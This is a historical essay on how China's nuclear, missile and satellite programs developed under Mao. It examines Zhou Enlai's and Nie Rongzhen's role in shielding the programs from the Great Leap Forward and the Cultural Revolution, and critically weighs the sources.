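In April 1956 Mao told the Politburo to pay for the bomb by cutting the military's share of the state budget. That share had been 30 percent under the first five-year plan, and he wanted to bring it down to about 20 percent so that the country could build more factories. *Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting* (Mao 1956) records him asking, "Do you really want an atomic bomb?" He argued that anyone who did would cut military spending rather than carry on as before.

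He then asked the Central Military Commission to discuss the matter. This consultation was limited, because Mao chaired the commission and a general who defended the existing budget would now seem not to want the bomb. In November Zhou passed on a further directive from Mao to slow the growth of the defense industry as a whole while starting work on the atomic bomb, missiles, remote control and long-range aircraft.

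The twelve-year plan for science and technology, which the government drafted that year, was much less Mao's own work. Wang argues that it came out of bargaining between Mao and Zhou and between the Party and the scientists, whereas standard Chinese accounts treat it as the blueprint of a united and far-sighted leadership. Its origin was also partly accidental. V. A. Kovda, a Soviet soil scientist advising the Academy, proposed national planning in January 1955. When the Politburo considered his proposal that April, Liu Shaoqi presided because Mao and Zhou were both out of town.

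Mao and Zhou disagreed about whether the Party could trust scientists trained in the West. During an earlier campaign to reform intellectuals' thinking, junior colleagues had publicly denounced senior scholars, and several people at the Academy's Shanghai branch had killed themselves. In January 1956 Zhou told a Party conference that the vast majority of intellectuals now belonged to the working class. This was close to a promise of safety, since the Party claimed to rule for that class and treated "bourgeois" experts as suspects.

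Mao spoke six days later and was more grudging. He estimated that 30 to 40 percent of intellectuals were progressive, a similar share were in the middle, and 10 to 20 percent were laggards who might still be converted. Some officials in the audience had said they could do without intellectuals. Mao told them that a technological revolution was impossible without such people: "We crude types won't do." The Party's formal circular on the conference omitted Zhou's statement about the working class.

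The conference had been Zhou's idea, but Wang considers Mao's endorsement crucial. Wang thinks Mao agreed because he wanted faster industrial growth and needed experts to get it, not because he had come to trust them. Zhou may have seen Mao's temporary optimism as an opportunity to improve the scientists' position.

The scientists had real influence over the plan. About 1,000 of them suggested problems for it to cover, and some 600 specialists then lived in a Beijing hotel for four or five months to turn the suggestions into a single document. Qian Xuesen headed the drafting group. He won a critical argument for giving missiles priority over aircraft by pointing out that a missile flies only once, so its materials don't have to last as long as an aircraft's.

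The scientists lost on other points. The leadership's slogan was to choose important fields and catch up quickly. Some scientists wanted to add comprehensive planning and "a solid foundation", but the non-scientists in charge rejected the longer version as too diffuse. The leaders also ruled that practical tasks should determine which disciplines received support. Scientists feared this would starve basic research, and with Zhou's backing they obtained an extra task for theoretical work in the natural sciences. The final list had 57 tasks, and by 1963 officials believed that 50 had met their goals for 1962.

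The plan is therefore good evidence that other people could shape policy under Mao. But they could do so only while he allowed it, and their gains did not protect them afterward. In 1957, after many intellectuals had criticized the Party at Mao's invitation, he launched the Anti-Rightist campaign, which sent hundreds of thousands of them to labor camps or other harsh punishment. According to TDHJ, the Party labeled 30 percent of Peking University's physics graduates rightists. In a speech in March 1957, Mao had called intellectuals "workers of intellectual labor." When the Party published the speech in 1964, it replaced that phrase with a passage on their bourgeois nature.

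Wang concludes that the commitment to nuclear weapons that Mao, Zhou and the scientists shared was the only part of the 1956 consensus to survive these years.

### 1958 to 1960: a deadline and a slogan

Mao's promise of June 1958 that China would have atom bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles within ten years reads more like a boast than a plan. In *Address by Mao Zedong to the Enlarged Meeting* (Mao 1958), he promises the navy's commander "a bit of a navy", tells the air force's commander that his prospects are good, and then turns to the atom bomb, which he calls "not really a big deal". He says China will make some because some people say that a country without one counts for nothing. He gives no technical basis for the ten-year figure, and nothing in the excerpt suggests that an engineer had supplied one. The bomb program was already three years old, so the speech mostly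 added a deadline and the goals of building hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles.

Another text often credited to Mao in the same month, the *Directive Regarding the Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs* (1958), is poor evidence of what he ordered that year. In this text, which comes from a compilation of the Red Guard era, Mao says it is excellent that Khrushchev won't give China advanced technology, because the debt would be hard to repay. But in June 1958 Moscow was still promising China a teaching model of the bomb, and it didn't withdraw that promise for another year. The official edition dates the same lines to July 1960, so the compilers probably joined remarks from different occasions.

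Neither text mentions a satellite. Chinese histories usually date Mao's call for one to a Party congress in May 1958. By the same accounts, Deng Xiaoping, then the Party's general secretary, told the Academy in early 1959 to postpone the launch because the country couldn't afford it. China did not orbit a satellite until 1970. This is the closest officials came to shelving one of Mao's goals for the program, but there is no sign that Mao objected, so he may simply not have minded waiting.

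Resisting Mao in 1958 would have taken courage. That year he openly attacked Zhou for a "rightist tendency" over the pace of economic growth. Zhou offered to resign as premier, but the Party did not accept.

Nie Rongzhen and Zhou worked out the policy of self-reliance before Mao gave it his phrasing. In *Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology* (Nie 1960), dated 3 July 1960, Nie told Mao that Moscow was refusing to share defense technology and was delaying, deflecting or ignoring Chinese requests, even where the two countries had signed agreements. He wrote that Soviet designs and equipment had been very helpful in the early 1950s but had also taught the Chinese to hold out their hands. He compared the situation to the war years, when a Nationalist general withheld the Communist army's pay and the Communists began producing their own food and clothing.

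Eight days later Zhou turned this into working rules. In *Some Remarks by Zhou Enlai on a Report by Nie Rongzhen* (1960), he said China should still ask for what Moscow had agreed to supply, but without pressing. It should make fewer new requests but not stop altogether, since stopping might backfire. Officials should give Soviet experts a warm send-off when their contracts ended. If Moscow recalled an expert early, they should ask once for him to stay and then drop the matter.

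In a talk at Beidaihe on 18 July 1960 (*Mao Zedong's Talk at the Beidaihe Central Committee Work Conference*), Mao welcomed Khrushchev's refusal to help and pointed out that the Soviet Union had also built socialism alone between 1917 and 1945. He added that China should not forget what the Soviet people had given it. His officials could hardly have refused self-reliance, because Moscow had removed the alternative. The remaining choice was whether to continue the programs during a famine, and in 1961 Mao supported Nie, who wanted to continue.

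### What the Great Leap Forward cost the program

Mao's own economic policy caused much of the hardship the program worked under. The Great Leap Forward was based on the idea that mass enthusiasm could replace expertise, which suited rocketry badly. Nie, who was responsible for the missiles, later recalled that "everyone wanted to go into space, with their own rocket models", and that they had learned otherwise from experience. He thought the Leap had backfired on the whole, but Wang notes that some officials involved in science policy defended it and believed its mobilization produced breakthroughs that would otherwise have been impossible.

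The famine also reached the weapons sites. TDHJ writes that many people in the program were starving by the early 1960s. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* describes facilities so remote that their experts went hungry during the hard times under Mao. Both accounts are brief and secondhand, and neither gives the number of people affected or how long the hunger lasted.

It is hard to say how many months the Great Leap Forward delayed the program. Work slowed badly at Plant 221, but the Soviet withdrawal in the same years also stopped projects, so the delays had at least two causes, which nobody has cleanly separated. The Leap's clearest damage was political, because it gave the officials who wanted to suspend work on the bomb in 1961 their best argument. Mao then let the program keep people and supplies that the rest of the country needed, which protected it from a shortage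 he had helped create.

No committee stopped Mao from launching the Great Leap Forward or made him abandon it in time to prevent the famine. Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, criticized it in a letter to Mao in the summer of 1959, and Mao replaced him with Lin Biao. Mao did this even though Peng was a marshal and a member of the Politburo, and even though the economy was clearly a proper concern for a minister who wanted modern weapons.

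### A limit on Mao, or his instrument

Mao could do this to a defense minister, yet he interfered little with the Central Special Commission. One explanation is that the commission and the Party and military bodies around it held him back.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans gave this idea its theoretical basis. He argues that scientists build bombs efficiently when managers respect their professional judgment. This respect is more common in states where officials follow established rules than in "neo-patrimonial" states, where the ruler can exercise power capriciously. Capricious rulers tend to meddle, and their programs stall. *How did China's nuclear weapons project succeed?* (2012), a chapter of Hymans's book on nuclear programs, treats China as a crucial test of this theory. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) summarize and criticize the theory in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No.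 3*.

Mao's China seemed poorly suited to running a fast program. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2013) review of the same book, Hymans attributes the program's speed to both Mao's hard push for the bomb and the freedom that Nie, an organizational "genius", had to manage the work. TDHJ goes further and argues that the Politburo and the army protected the program from Mao. It says Liu Shaoqi and Zhou countered his ideological zeal, and it credits Nie with the "Fourteen Articles on Scientific Work", rules that put respect for scientists' professional autonomy in writing.

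The other explanation is that the commission was Mao's instrument. He approved its creation and wanted the weapons it was making, and ministers obeyed Zhou because they knew he did. On this view, Mao stayed out of the details because he had no reason to get involved.

| Situation | If the commission limited Mao | If it was his instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and the members agree | The work goes smoothly | The work goes smoothly |
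| Mao wants something the members think unwise | They can refuse, or delay him for long, and keep their posts | They give way, or he replaces or bypasses them |
| Mao turns on the chairman | Colleagues can protect him | Colleagues join the attack |

The success of 1964 belongs in the top row, where both explanations predict the same thing. Only an open disagreement could distinguish between them. For example, Mao might have demanded a test that Zhou and his engineers considered unsafe. If they had refused and stayed in office, the commission would have limited him. If they had gone ahead anyway, it would have been his instrument.

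There is no documented case of anyone refusing to carry out an order from Mao about the nuclear or missile programs. Zhou's published letters contain no clash over either, and the argument that Mao's control was limited does not provide an example. The examples of Mao's "intervention" in TDHJ are the Anti-Rightist campaign, the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, which were national campaigns that damaged the program rather than orders about it. Nie overruled army radicals when he stopped them from persecuting his technical staff, but he was not overruling Mao, who approved protective measures himself.

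Without a recorded case of officials defying Mao, the program's smooth years can't show that his power over it had limits, because officials who never tested his patience would have left the same record as officials who could have defied him. The lack of such a case doesn't prove that Mao always got his way, since the Party chose which letters to print.

*Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies, 1958-1972*, an American study that the Nautilus Institute released in 2012, describes factions under Mao and Liu Shaoqi that disagreed about military modernization. This is weak evidence that Mao's authority was limited. The study was written outside China before the documents became available, and it dates the decision to pursue nuclear weapons to May 1958, more than three years too late.

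The reviews of Hymans's book also weaken the link between a state's institutions and its leaders' restraint. Matthew Fuhrmann points out in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues that China's leaders respected their nuclear scientists, at least until the 1964 test, although the country had the type of government that should have led them to meddle. Another contributor, Gaurav Kampani, sees more political interference in Maoist China's bomb project than in Iraq's, where Saddam Hussein left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and still got no bomb. Kampani attributes the different outcomes to China's stronger scientific professionalism. He concludes that states under personal rule can succeed if they have partly built, or can draw on, rule-based management and scientific capacity.

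Kampani's version seems the most accurate. Kampani credits Nie's rules and Zhou's procedures with making the work efficient, but does not assume that they bound Mao. The rules could help as long as Mao left them alone. Wang describes the early 1960s as a brief return to the liberal climate of 1956, which the Cultural Revolution brought to an end in 1966.

Mao's dependence on his staff for facts was a weaker but real limit on his power. A leader in that position can choose only among the options his staff give him, as when Zhou wrote to Mao offering three dates for the first test. This gave the commission influence, and it may have saved Mao from some bad ideas. But Zhou ended the letter by asking Mao to have a secretary telephone him with the decision, and Zhou had no way to appeal it.

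Disputes outside the weapons program also suggest that the special commission was Mao's instrument. In 1956 Zhou argued for slower and more balanced growth and, with Soviet support, prevailed for a time. Mao reversed the result two years later and punished Zhou for it. Mao may have been more willing to defer to experts on physics than on farming. Still, Zhou was premier and could not keep a victory over Mao in economics, his own field of government, so chairing the commission probably would not have protected him better.

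### The Politburo turns on Zhou, 1973

In late 1973 the Politburo spent more than two weeks denouncing Zhou on Mao's instructions, at what Party historians call the "help Zhou" meetings. Zhou's position had looked stronger than ever after Lin Biao died in 1971. He was second only to Mao in the leadership, and foreign newspapers praised him for the new relationship with the United States. The fullest reconstruction of the meetings is Shi Yun's *1973年基辛格訪華與「幫周會議」風波* ("Kissinger's 1973 visit to China and the storm over the 'help Zhou' meetings") (2006), which draws on American transcripts, official Party biographies, memoirs and interviews.

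The trouble had begun that summer, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war in June. Zhou praised a Foreign Ministry bulletin in which staff wrote that the two powers were moving closer to dominating the world together. Mao, who thought their rivalry mattered more, dismissed the bulletin in crude terms. Zhou had the ministry withdraw it and took the blame. Mao then complained to two radical allies that the ministry sent him small matters every day and never discussed large ones. One of them, Zhang Chunqiao, wrote a similar warning into the main report for the next Party congress. Zhou had to read the report aloud on 24 August, and Mao nodded when Zhou reached that passage.

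Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, arrived in Beijing on 10 November. He told Zhou that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had said that Washington and Moscow shared a responsibility to stop China from becoming a nuclear power. Mao was not alarmed and told Kissinger that China's nuclear weapons were no bigger than a little finger. Shi takes this to mean that China had too few of them to be Moscow's main target.

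Late on 13 November Kissinger offered Zhou early warning of Soviet missile launches, using American satellites and a direct line to Beijing. Zhou said he would have to study the idea. At a last private meeting the next morning, he signed nothing but told Kissinger that cooperation on early warning would be a great help if nobody could detect it, and that he and Marshal Ye Jianying would be responsible for it on the Chinese side.

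Two interpreters with regular access to Mao, Wang Hairong and Tang Wensheng, checked the transcript with Zhou and reported to Mao, who was furious. On 17 November he told the Politburo to meet and criticize the errors in the talks. His wife, Jiang Qing, accused Zhou of "right capitulationism", the Party's term for surrendering to an enemy. Zhou struck the table and answered that nobody could pin that charge on him. The next day Mao gave explicit instructions to criticize both Zhou and Ye.

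From 21 November the Politburo met every night. Wang Hongwen, a young radical, replaced Zhou as chairman of the meetings, and Zhou sat alone in an armchair with the others in a circle around him. The two interpreters carried reports to Mao and brought back his instructions. Every Politburo member who attended criticized Zhou, as Mao required. Zhou's hands shook so badly that he asked a colleague to help with his notes, but the interpreters angrily stopped the colleague from helping and told Zhou to write his self-criticism alone. Ye and Ji Dengkui, another member, asked after Zhou's health in private.

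Mao also used the meetings to judge other people. Deng Xiaoping had recently returned from disgrace and was not yet in the Politburo. He said nothing until near the end, when he warned Zhou to be careful, saying Zhou was one step from the chairman's position. Mao was delighted to hear that Deng had spoken up.

On 9 December Mao ended the affair. He approved of the meetings but said speakers were wrong to call Zhou's conduct a new struggle over the Party's political line and to claim that Zhou was impatient to replace him. He said Jiang Qing was the impatient one, and he refused her request to enlarge the Politburo Standing Committee. Zhou kept his office and continued to receive foreign guests.

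The quarrel shows how little Zhou could rely on his rank or his colleagues, even as chairman of the Central Special Commission. The Politburo was supposed to be the Party's leading collective body, but it started and stopped the criticism when Mao told it to. Nobody at the meetings defended Zhou, although he had more experience and foreign prestige than anyone else there. The quarrel concerned diplomacy rather than the management of weapons, so it is not a case of Mao overruling the commission.

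The cause remains disputed. Some people at the time heard rumors that Zhou had yielded to an American offer of nuclear protection, while others thought the issue was Taiwan. After the Cultural Revolution, some in the Party argued that Zhou had made no mistake and that Mao had gone back on his own policy of working with Washington against Moscow. Shi finds from the transcripts that Zhou followed that policy and conceded nothing on Taiwan, but showed real interest in the American proposal. Shi thinks the deeper reason was Mao's fear that Zhou would repudiate the Cultural Revolution after Mao's own death. Mao had distrusted Zhou's judgment for decades, and his grievances included Zhou's resistance to rapid growth in 1956.

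The witnesses also disagree about whether Zhou asked Mao's permission before he answered Kissinger. The diplomat Qiao Guanhua recalled that Zhou told him that morning that Mao had agreed. Mao's secretary, Zhang Yufeng, recalled that Zhou had not reported to Mao, and in other accounts Zhou arrived and found Mao asleep. Shi leans toward the secretary's version because Qiao never saw Zhou speak to Mao. If Qiao was right, Mao had Zhou denounced for an answer Mao himself had approved. If Zhang was right, Zhou acted without permission on a single morning, on a matter where he had not yet promised anything.

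## How the program was shielded from the Cultural Revolution

In 1966, Zhou and Nie Rongzhen began protecting the weapons program from the Cultural Revolution, which Mao had launched. Zhou already depended on Mao's goodwill, and neither man could openly oppose the campaign, but they could try to keep it away from particular people and places. Shielding here means measures that keep a program's people, sites and supplies working during political upheaval.

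The program's people, sites and supplies needed different kinds of protection. Scientists needed someone who could stop crowds from dragging them to rallies. Test sites needed guards and a rule barring Red Guards from entering. Supplies were harder to protect because ordinary factories all over the country made the program's steel, chemicals and electronics. A strike at any of them, or a blocked railway line nearby, could delay the work.

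A program can also stay on schedule while losing staff if others take over their jobs or the hardest work is already done. Zhao Jiuzhang, a geophysicist who had led the early satellite work, killed himself in 1968, and the satellite still launched in April 1970. An on-time launch is therefore weak evidence that the staff were safe.

### Orders and soldiers

The main measures came over three years, most of them in the first eight months. The table gives only a month or a year where Chinese accounts are vague about the exact date or conflict.

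| Date | Measure | Who acted | Authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 1966 | "Sixteen Points", with a clause on treating scientists carefully | Central Committee | Mao, who led the meeting |
| 30 August 1966 | List of prominent people to protect | Zhou | Mao's note on a victim's letter |
| December 1966 | Decision to put satellite work under the army | Central Special Commission | The army's chain of command |
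| 28 January 1967 | "Eight Articles" against disorder in the army | Nie, two other marshals and Lin Biao | Mao's approval |
| 17 March 1967 | Military control of the Seventh Ministry | Party leadership | Mao's approval and the army's force |
| March 1967 | Army takeover of defense research institutes | Nie | Mao's approval |
| 1968 or 1969 | List of missile specialists to protect | Zhou | The army's force |
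| July 1969 | Meetings with rival factions over the satellite rocket | Zhou | Zhou's rank, with Mao behind him |

In the Sixteen Points, the campaign's charter, the Central Committee told activists to go gently with scientists and technicians who were patriotic, worked hard and had no illicit ties to a foreign country. It also asked them to take special care of those who had made contributions. Activists could easily dispute whether a particular scientist met these conditions. Many of the program's researchers had studied in the United States or Britain, and activists regarded such people as spies, according to Wikipedia's *Two Bombs, One Satellite*.

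In September 1966 the Central Committee also told Red Guards to stay out of factories. That rule lasted about three months, until the radicals won new regulations that let workers form their own rebel groups.

The parts of the program under the army were better protected. In January 1967, Nie and two other marshals, Ye Jianying and Xu Xiangqian, argued with Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, and her allies over whether to extend the campaign into the armed forces. The marshals then went to Lin Biao, and together they drew up the Eight Articles. These banned raids on military headquarters and the seizure of technical files, and kept activists away from units that handled war preparations or secrets. The articles covered the Defense Science and Technology Commission and the test sites, but not the civilian ministries and their factories.

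Military control closed part of that gap. Under this system, a committee of officers took over a civilian ministry or plant and had power over its gates, files, communications and staff. Science and Technology Daily (2015) dates the decision to impose military control on the Seventh Ministry to 17 March 1967. In a broader request, which Chinese chronologies usually date to 20 March, Nie asked Mao to let the army take over and reorganize the institutes doing defense research, and Mao agreed.

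On 16 February, Nie and several other senior leaders denounced the Central Cultural Revolution Group, the radical committee that ran the campaign. Mao sided with the committee, and from March Nie had to sit through seven meetings at which colleagues criticized him. During the same weeks, Mao accepted Nie's advice on the institutes. Nie had little political standing left to press him, so Mao most likely accepted the advice because he wanted the weapons and thought Nie was right about how to get them.

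The factions inside the Seventh Ministry survived military control. The two largest, which called themselves "915" and "916", kept fighting over who should run the ministry. The officers could secure buildings more easily than they could get engineers from the two hostile groups to work on the same rocket.

Zhou did much of that job himself, usually by meeting leaders of both sides in person. He couldn't order the groups to disband, because Mao had encouraged people to form them, but he could insist that they agree on one task and let the necessary people work on it. This took a lot of time for a premier who was also running the government and trying to protect himself, and each settlement covered only the task at hand.

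### Two lists of protected people

Accounts of how Zhou protected scientists often treat two separate events as one. Wikipedia says that a special list, which Zhou made and Mao approved in August 1966, protected Qian Xuesen and a few others. Another account dates the list to 30 August 1966 but says Zhou drew it up because workers from a rival faction had killed Yao Tongbin, a specialist in missile materials. Yao's death can't have prompted the list, because he died almost two years later, in June 1968.

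A different crisis led to the August 1966 list. On the night of 23–24 August, Red Guards in Beijing gave China's small non-Communist parties 72 hours to dissolve (He 1998, *文化大革命中的民主黨派*, "The democratic parties in the Cultural Revolution"). The Communist Party had tolerated these parties as junior partners. From 25 August, their headquarters put up notices saying they had stopped work. Red Guards raided the homes of the parties' leaders and of business people, religious figures and senior intellectuals outside the Communist Party.

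One of the victims was Zhang Shizhao, an elderly lawyer and scholar who had known Mao for decades. After Red Guards ransacked his house, he wrote to Mao, who passed the letter to Zhou with a note that Zhang should be protected. Zhou used the note to protect many more people. He drew up a list of people to protect, which the Party later printed in his selected works. It opens with about a dozen names, including Song Qingling, the widow of the republic's founder Sun Yat-sen, and Fu Zuoyi, the general who had surrendered Beijing to the Communists. The closest to a scientist among them is Guo Moruo, who was president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences but a poet and historian by profession.

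Below the names, Zhou added whole categories of officials, including ministers and vice-ministers. Qian had been a vice-minister of the Seventh Ministry since 1965, according to Science and Technology Daily, so the list would have covered him. This is probably the true part of Wikipedia's version. The list would not have covered an engineer like Yao.

Zhou protected Zhang Shizhao by posting soldiers at his door, having his books returned and arranging a stay in an army hospital where Red Guards couldn't reach him. He could do this for a few dozen famous people, but not for every vice-minister in Beijing. The coal minister, Zhang Linzhi, belonged to one of the protected categories, but he died in January 1967 after rebels in his own ministry tortured him.

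The other list did follow Yao's death. In the usual Chinese accounts, Zhou told the officers in charge of the Seventh Ministry to name its most important specialists and authorized the officers to use armed force if anyone tried to seize them. These accounts put the list at several hundred names, but some date the order to soon after the killing and others to a meeting in August 1969. Qian seems to have had some protection earlier, since Science and Technology Daily mentions the military takeover of March 1967 together with Zhou's personal instruction to protect him and other scientists.

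There were therefore almost certainly two lists, and someone gave the second the date of the first. The usual reference for the version involving Yao is Mark Stokes's chapter on the army and the missile program in Burkitt, Wortzel and Scobell's *The Lessons of History* (2003). A chapter on that subject would have reason to include a list of missile engineers, but not one headed by Sun Yat-sen's widow.

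Zhou protected the weapons scientists later and less widely than the mistaken version suggests, in which they had a special guarantee from the first month of Red Guard violence. Most of them had only the general language of the Sixteen Points and whatever protection the army could give them at their workplace. Zhou drew up a list for them after one of the most important had died.

### The hydrogen bomb

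Most of the difficult science behind the successful test of June 1967 was complete before that year began, so the test is weaker evidence that shielding worked than it seems, even though it came in one of the most violent years of the Cultural Revolution. In *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, the nuclear analyst Hui Zhang (2024) counts the test of 28 December 1966 as China's first hydrogen bomb, which would mean China needed 26 months after its first atomic test, rather than 32. Chinese accounts usually call the December explosion a test of the principle, because the designers limited its force and set it off on a tower.

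The designers knew by the end of 1966 that their method worked. Red Guards had been active for about four months by then, but rebels did not begin seizing power in ministries and provinces on a large scale until January 1967. The designers still had to build a full-size bomb that an aircraft could drop, so the program had to keep its plants and test site running for less than six more months.

Nie directed both tests at the site. The June 1967 test, the country's most important weapons test, took place during a series of meetings about his political errors. Chinese accounts say the builders had moved it up from October because they wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before France did. That goal probably helped, because rival factions could agree on it.

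The radicals also had reasons to leave the tests alone. A successful test made their movement look productive, and a faction that wrecked one would have had to answer to Mao. On 1 January 1967, Peking Review's *China Successfully Conducts New Nuclear Explosion* presented the December test as a "magnificent fruit" of the Cultural Revolution. This helps explain why the campaign's leaders let the work continue, but it is poor evidence of what caused the success, since the designers had started work well before the campaign.

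### The satellite

The satellite is better evidence of shielding because the project went through almost four years of disorder before the launch. It had begun in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body. According to Science and Technology Daily, the Academy set up a committee on interplanetary flight in 1963 to make long-range plans, with Qian and Zhao Jiuzhang among its four heads.

In December 1966 the Central Special Commission decided to move the satellite project to a new space technology academy with Qian as its head. The academy belonged to the armed forces, so its staff came under military rules. The move probably helped the project more than anything else anyone did, because it took the work out of an institution that activists were tearing apart and put it in one they had orders to leave alone. The move took time, and Chinese histories usually date the academy's formal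 founding to February 1968.

Qian also tied the satellite to a missile that the army wanted anyway. He decided to build the launch rocket by adding a third, solid-fuel stage to the Dongfeng-4, a nuclear missile with a planned range of 5,000 kilometers, so anyone who delayed the rocket would also delay the missile.

The designers also simplified the satellite, which helped China keep to its launch target of about 1970. They dropped most of the planned scientific instruments and kept what they needed to get the satellite into orbit, track it, and let people on the ground see it and hear it play "The East Is Red". Erickson (2014) notes in *China's space development history* that it still outweighed the first satellites of the four earlier space powers combined.

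In the summer of 1969, the Seventh Ministry's factions could not agree to work together, which disrupted rocket testing. According to the usual Chinese accounts, Zhou called the factions' leaders and the ministry's officers to several meetings in July, had them name the people and units that the tests required, and told both sides to let those people work. The first flight of the Dongfeng-4 failed that November, and the second succeeded in January 1970. For the launch in April, the government posted as many as 600,000 people to guard the telephone lines connecting the tracking stations. Supplies and communications needed protection on this scale because they ran through places that no military committee controlled.

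Nie could do little by this stage. Party meetings had criticized him again in October 1968 and April 1969. He spent part of 1969 at a chemical plant and had to give up his post at the Defense Science and Technology Commission later that year, although Erickson dates the end of his term to 1970. In October 1969 he had to leave Beijing for Handan, about 400 kilometers to the south. The satellite reached orbit without him, so the program's protection did not depend on him. Important rescues in these years that didn't involve Zhou are much harder to find.

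### What slipped

Weapons that were nearly ready in 1966 generally did well. Science and Technology Daily records successful flights of the medium-range Dongfeng-3 missile on 26 May and 10 June 1967. That year the Hongqi-2 anti-aircraft missile went into production and shot down an American-built U-2 spy plane, and an anti-ship missile passed its firing tests.

Longer projects had more trouble. In 1963 Qian led a discussion involving 3,000 people that produced a plan for four missiles in eight years, ending with the intercontinental Dongfeng-5. By Erickson's dates, China flew the Dongfeng-5 in 1971, roughly on time, but did not fly it over its full range until 1980 or put it into service until 1981. China's first submarine-launched missile took even longer. Erickson dates a successful launch to 1988.

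Some of this delay would have happened without the Cultural Revolution. A missile that can cross an ocean needs bigger engines, better guidance and a warhead that survives a faster reentry, and for a submarine-launched missile, China also had to build the submarine. But the upheaval also damaged engineers' planning. In 1962 Qian had pushed for an American scheduling method, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, which the US Navy had used to build its Polaris missile. Planners put every task on one flow chart, so they could see which late part would delay the whole missile. Erickson writes that political turmoil disrupted the method from 1966 to 1978. The method depends on workshops reporting honestly and finishing in the agreed order, which was hard to do while factions were fighting over them.

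Shielding therefore worked better for getting a particular test done than for keeping a complicated program in order for ten years. Zhou could call a meeting about one rocket stage, but not about each of the thousands of smaller jobs that an intercontinental missile required.

### Universities, the Academy and aircraft

Sectors without this protection did far worse. Universities stopped admitting students by examination in 1966 and did not resume until 1977. Publications available by subscription within China fell from 650 in 1966 to 58 in 1968, according to the CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution*. China stopped sending scientific journals to Britain in October 1966. *新中国文革时期科技知识分子在“革命”语境中的价值选择* (Hou 2017), a study of the values and choices of scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a steep fall in their social position and severe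 damage to Chinese science.

Building the bomb had priority during the Cultural Revolution, but training the next physicists to build one did not, even when the same scientists did both. Peng Huanwu and Huang Zuqia, two theoretical physicists, had moved to the nuclear weapons academy but still returned to the Institute of Atomic Energy once a month to teach graduate students. One of the students recalls in *纪念黄祖洽先生诞辰百年* (2024), a tribute for the centenary of Huang's birth, that the lessons in plasma theory had lasted about half a year when the Cultural Revolution began. Activists "smashed" the graduate system, and the students lost touch with both men. When the students heard about the hydrogen bomb in June 1967, they guessed in private that their teachers had played a large part in it.

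Universities are an imperfect comparison, though. Mao wanted upheaval there because he thought professors were turning students against the revolution, but he had no such plans for the missile test sites. We would therefore expect some gap between the two sectors even if Zhou and Nie had done nothing.

The aircraft industry is a fairer comparison because it also supplied the armed forces. Erickson argues that rockets and satellites had powerful guardians, while aviation, which had lower priority, lacked such protection and suffered badly from infighting. The guardians he names include Zhou, Nie, Zhang Aiping and Luo Ruiqing. Luo is a doubtful example for these years because he fell from power in December 1965, before the Cultural Revolution began, but the argument still holds for Zhou and Nie.

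Missiles had taken priority over aircraft since 1956, and Erickson writes that missile development held back aircraft production. He also describes the aviation industry as less firmly established as an institution from the start. It entered the Cultural Revolution with fewer strong organizations, so its poor results can't all come from a lack of protection after 1966.

The comparisons suggest that priority status explains much of why the bombs and the satellite arrived on time, but less of what happened to the people who built them. The CIA study also reports damage to nuclear installations and the arrest of leading scientists. Its analysts worked from outside a closed country, so these details need caution, but Yao's death confirms that working on a top-priority missile did not make a scientist safe.

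### What the protection rested on

All these measures depended on the authority of Mao or of the army, which answered to him. Zhou's first list began with Mao's note about an old acquaintance. The Eight Articles needed Mao's signature even though four marshals, including the defense minister, had agreed on them. Zhou's meetings with the factions worked because their leaders believed he spoke for Mao, or at least that Mao would not side with them against him.

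Mao could also weaken a protection soon after granting it. On 6 April 1967, less than ten weeks after he approved the Eight Articles, the Central Military Commission issued ten new orders with his consent. They barred soldiers from firing on mass organizations and restricted their power to make arrests. Officers guarding a ministry now had to worry about being punished for defending it. This helps explain why Zhou had to give explicit permission for armed force when he asked for the list of missile specialists.

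No law backed these protections. China's 1954 constitution required a court or state prosecutor to approve any arrest, but factions held and beat people anyway, and by 1967 the courts and prosecutors were also under attack. The Central Special Commission could move a project into the army, but it had no police and no power to overrule the Central Cultural Revolution Group. Engineers who were not on Zhou's list had no independent office to appeal to.

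## Where the protection failed

Workers in the missile ministry killed Yao Tongbin, activists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences drove Zhao Jiuzhang to suicide, and military officers ran the deadliest purge, at the bomb factory. The attackers had little in common, but in every case people with the rank to stop them did not, and we need to explain why.

### Two factions and a minister

The Seventh Ministry's two factions, 915 and 916, took their names from the dates they formed, September 15 and 16, 1966. Office staff and factory workers made up most of 915, while scientists, engineers and technicians made up most of 916. Historians usually call 915 "conservative" and 916 "rebel". But 915's members called their own headquarters "revolutionary rebel" and dismissed 916 as a "monarchist corps", slang at the time for people who protected the old officials.

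In January 1967 Mao endorsed the rebels who had overthrown Shanghai's leaders, and factions all over China hurried to copy them. The 916 faction took over the Seventh Ministry on 23 January. This is usually described as a coup against the minister, an air force general named Wang Bingzhang, but Qian Xuesen also lost his position for several months, until Zhou Enlai intervened.

The losing faction gave a different account. According to Fei Ming Ti's *Behind-the-Scenes Story of the Yielding of Power in the Seventh Ministry* (1967), an article in a 915 newspaper, Wang and his colleagues arranged the handover. On 16 January the ministry's Party standing committee met at Wang's home and agreed to hand power to 916. Two days later a vice-minister, Liu Bingyan, told 916's delegates of the decision, and they protested that they weren't ready. Liu briefed the department heads on the evening of 22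 January, and the handover ceremony began at one in the morning. A man in the printing room named Miao refused to give up the ministry's official seal, so 916 members beat him and cut open the safe with an acetylene torch.

915 had an obvious motive for printing this. A faction gained standing by seizing power from disgraced officials, so 915 could undercut its rival by claiming that the officials had handed over power willingly. 915 also describes a private meeting in the minister's home without explaining how it knew about it. Its smaller claims are easier to believe, because other people in the ministry could check them. Colleagues would have known whether nine typewriters and 30 kilograms of ink had vanished from the printing room, and whether officials who had supposedly lost power were still issuing notices the same day.

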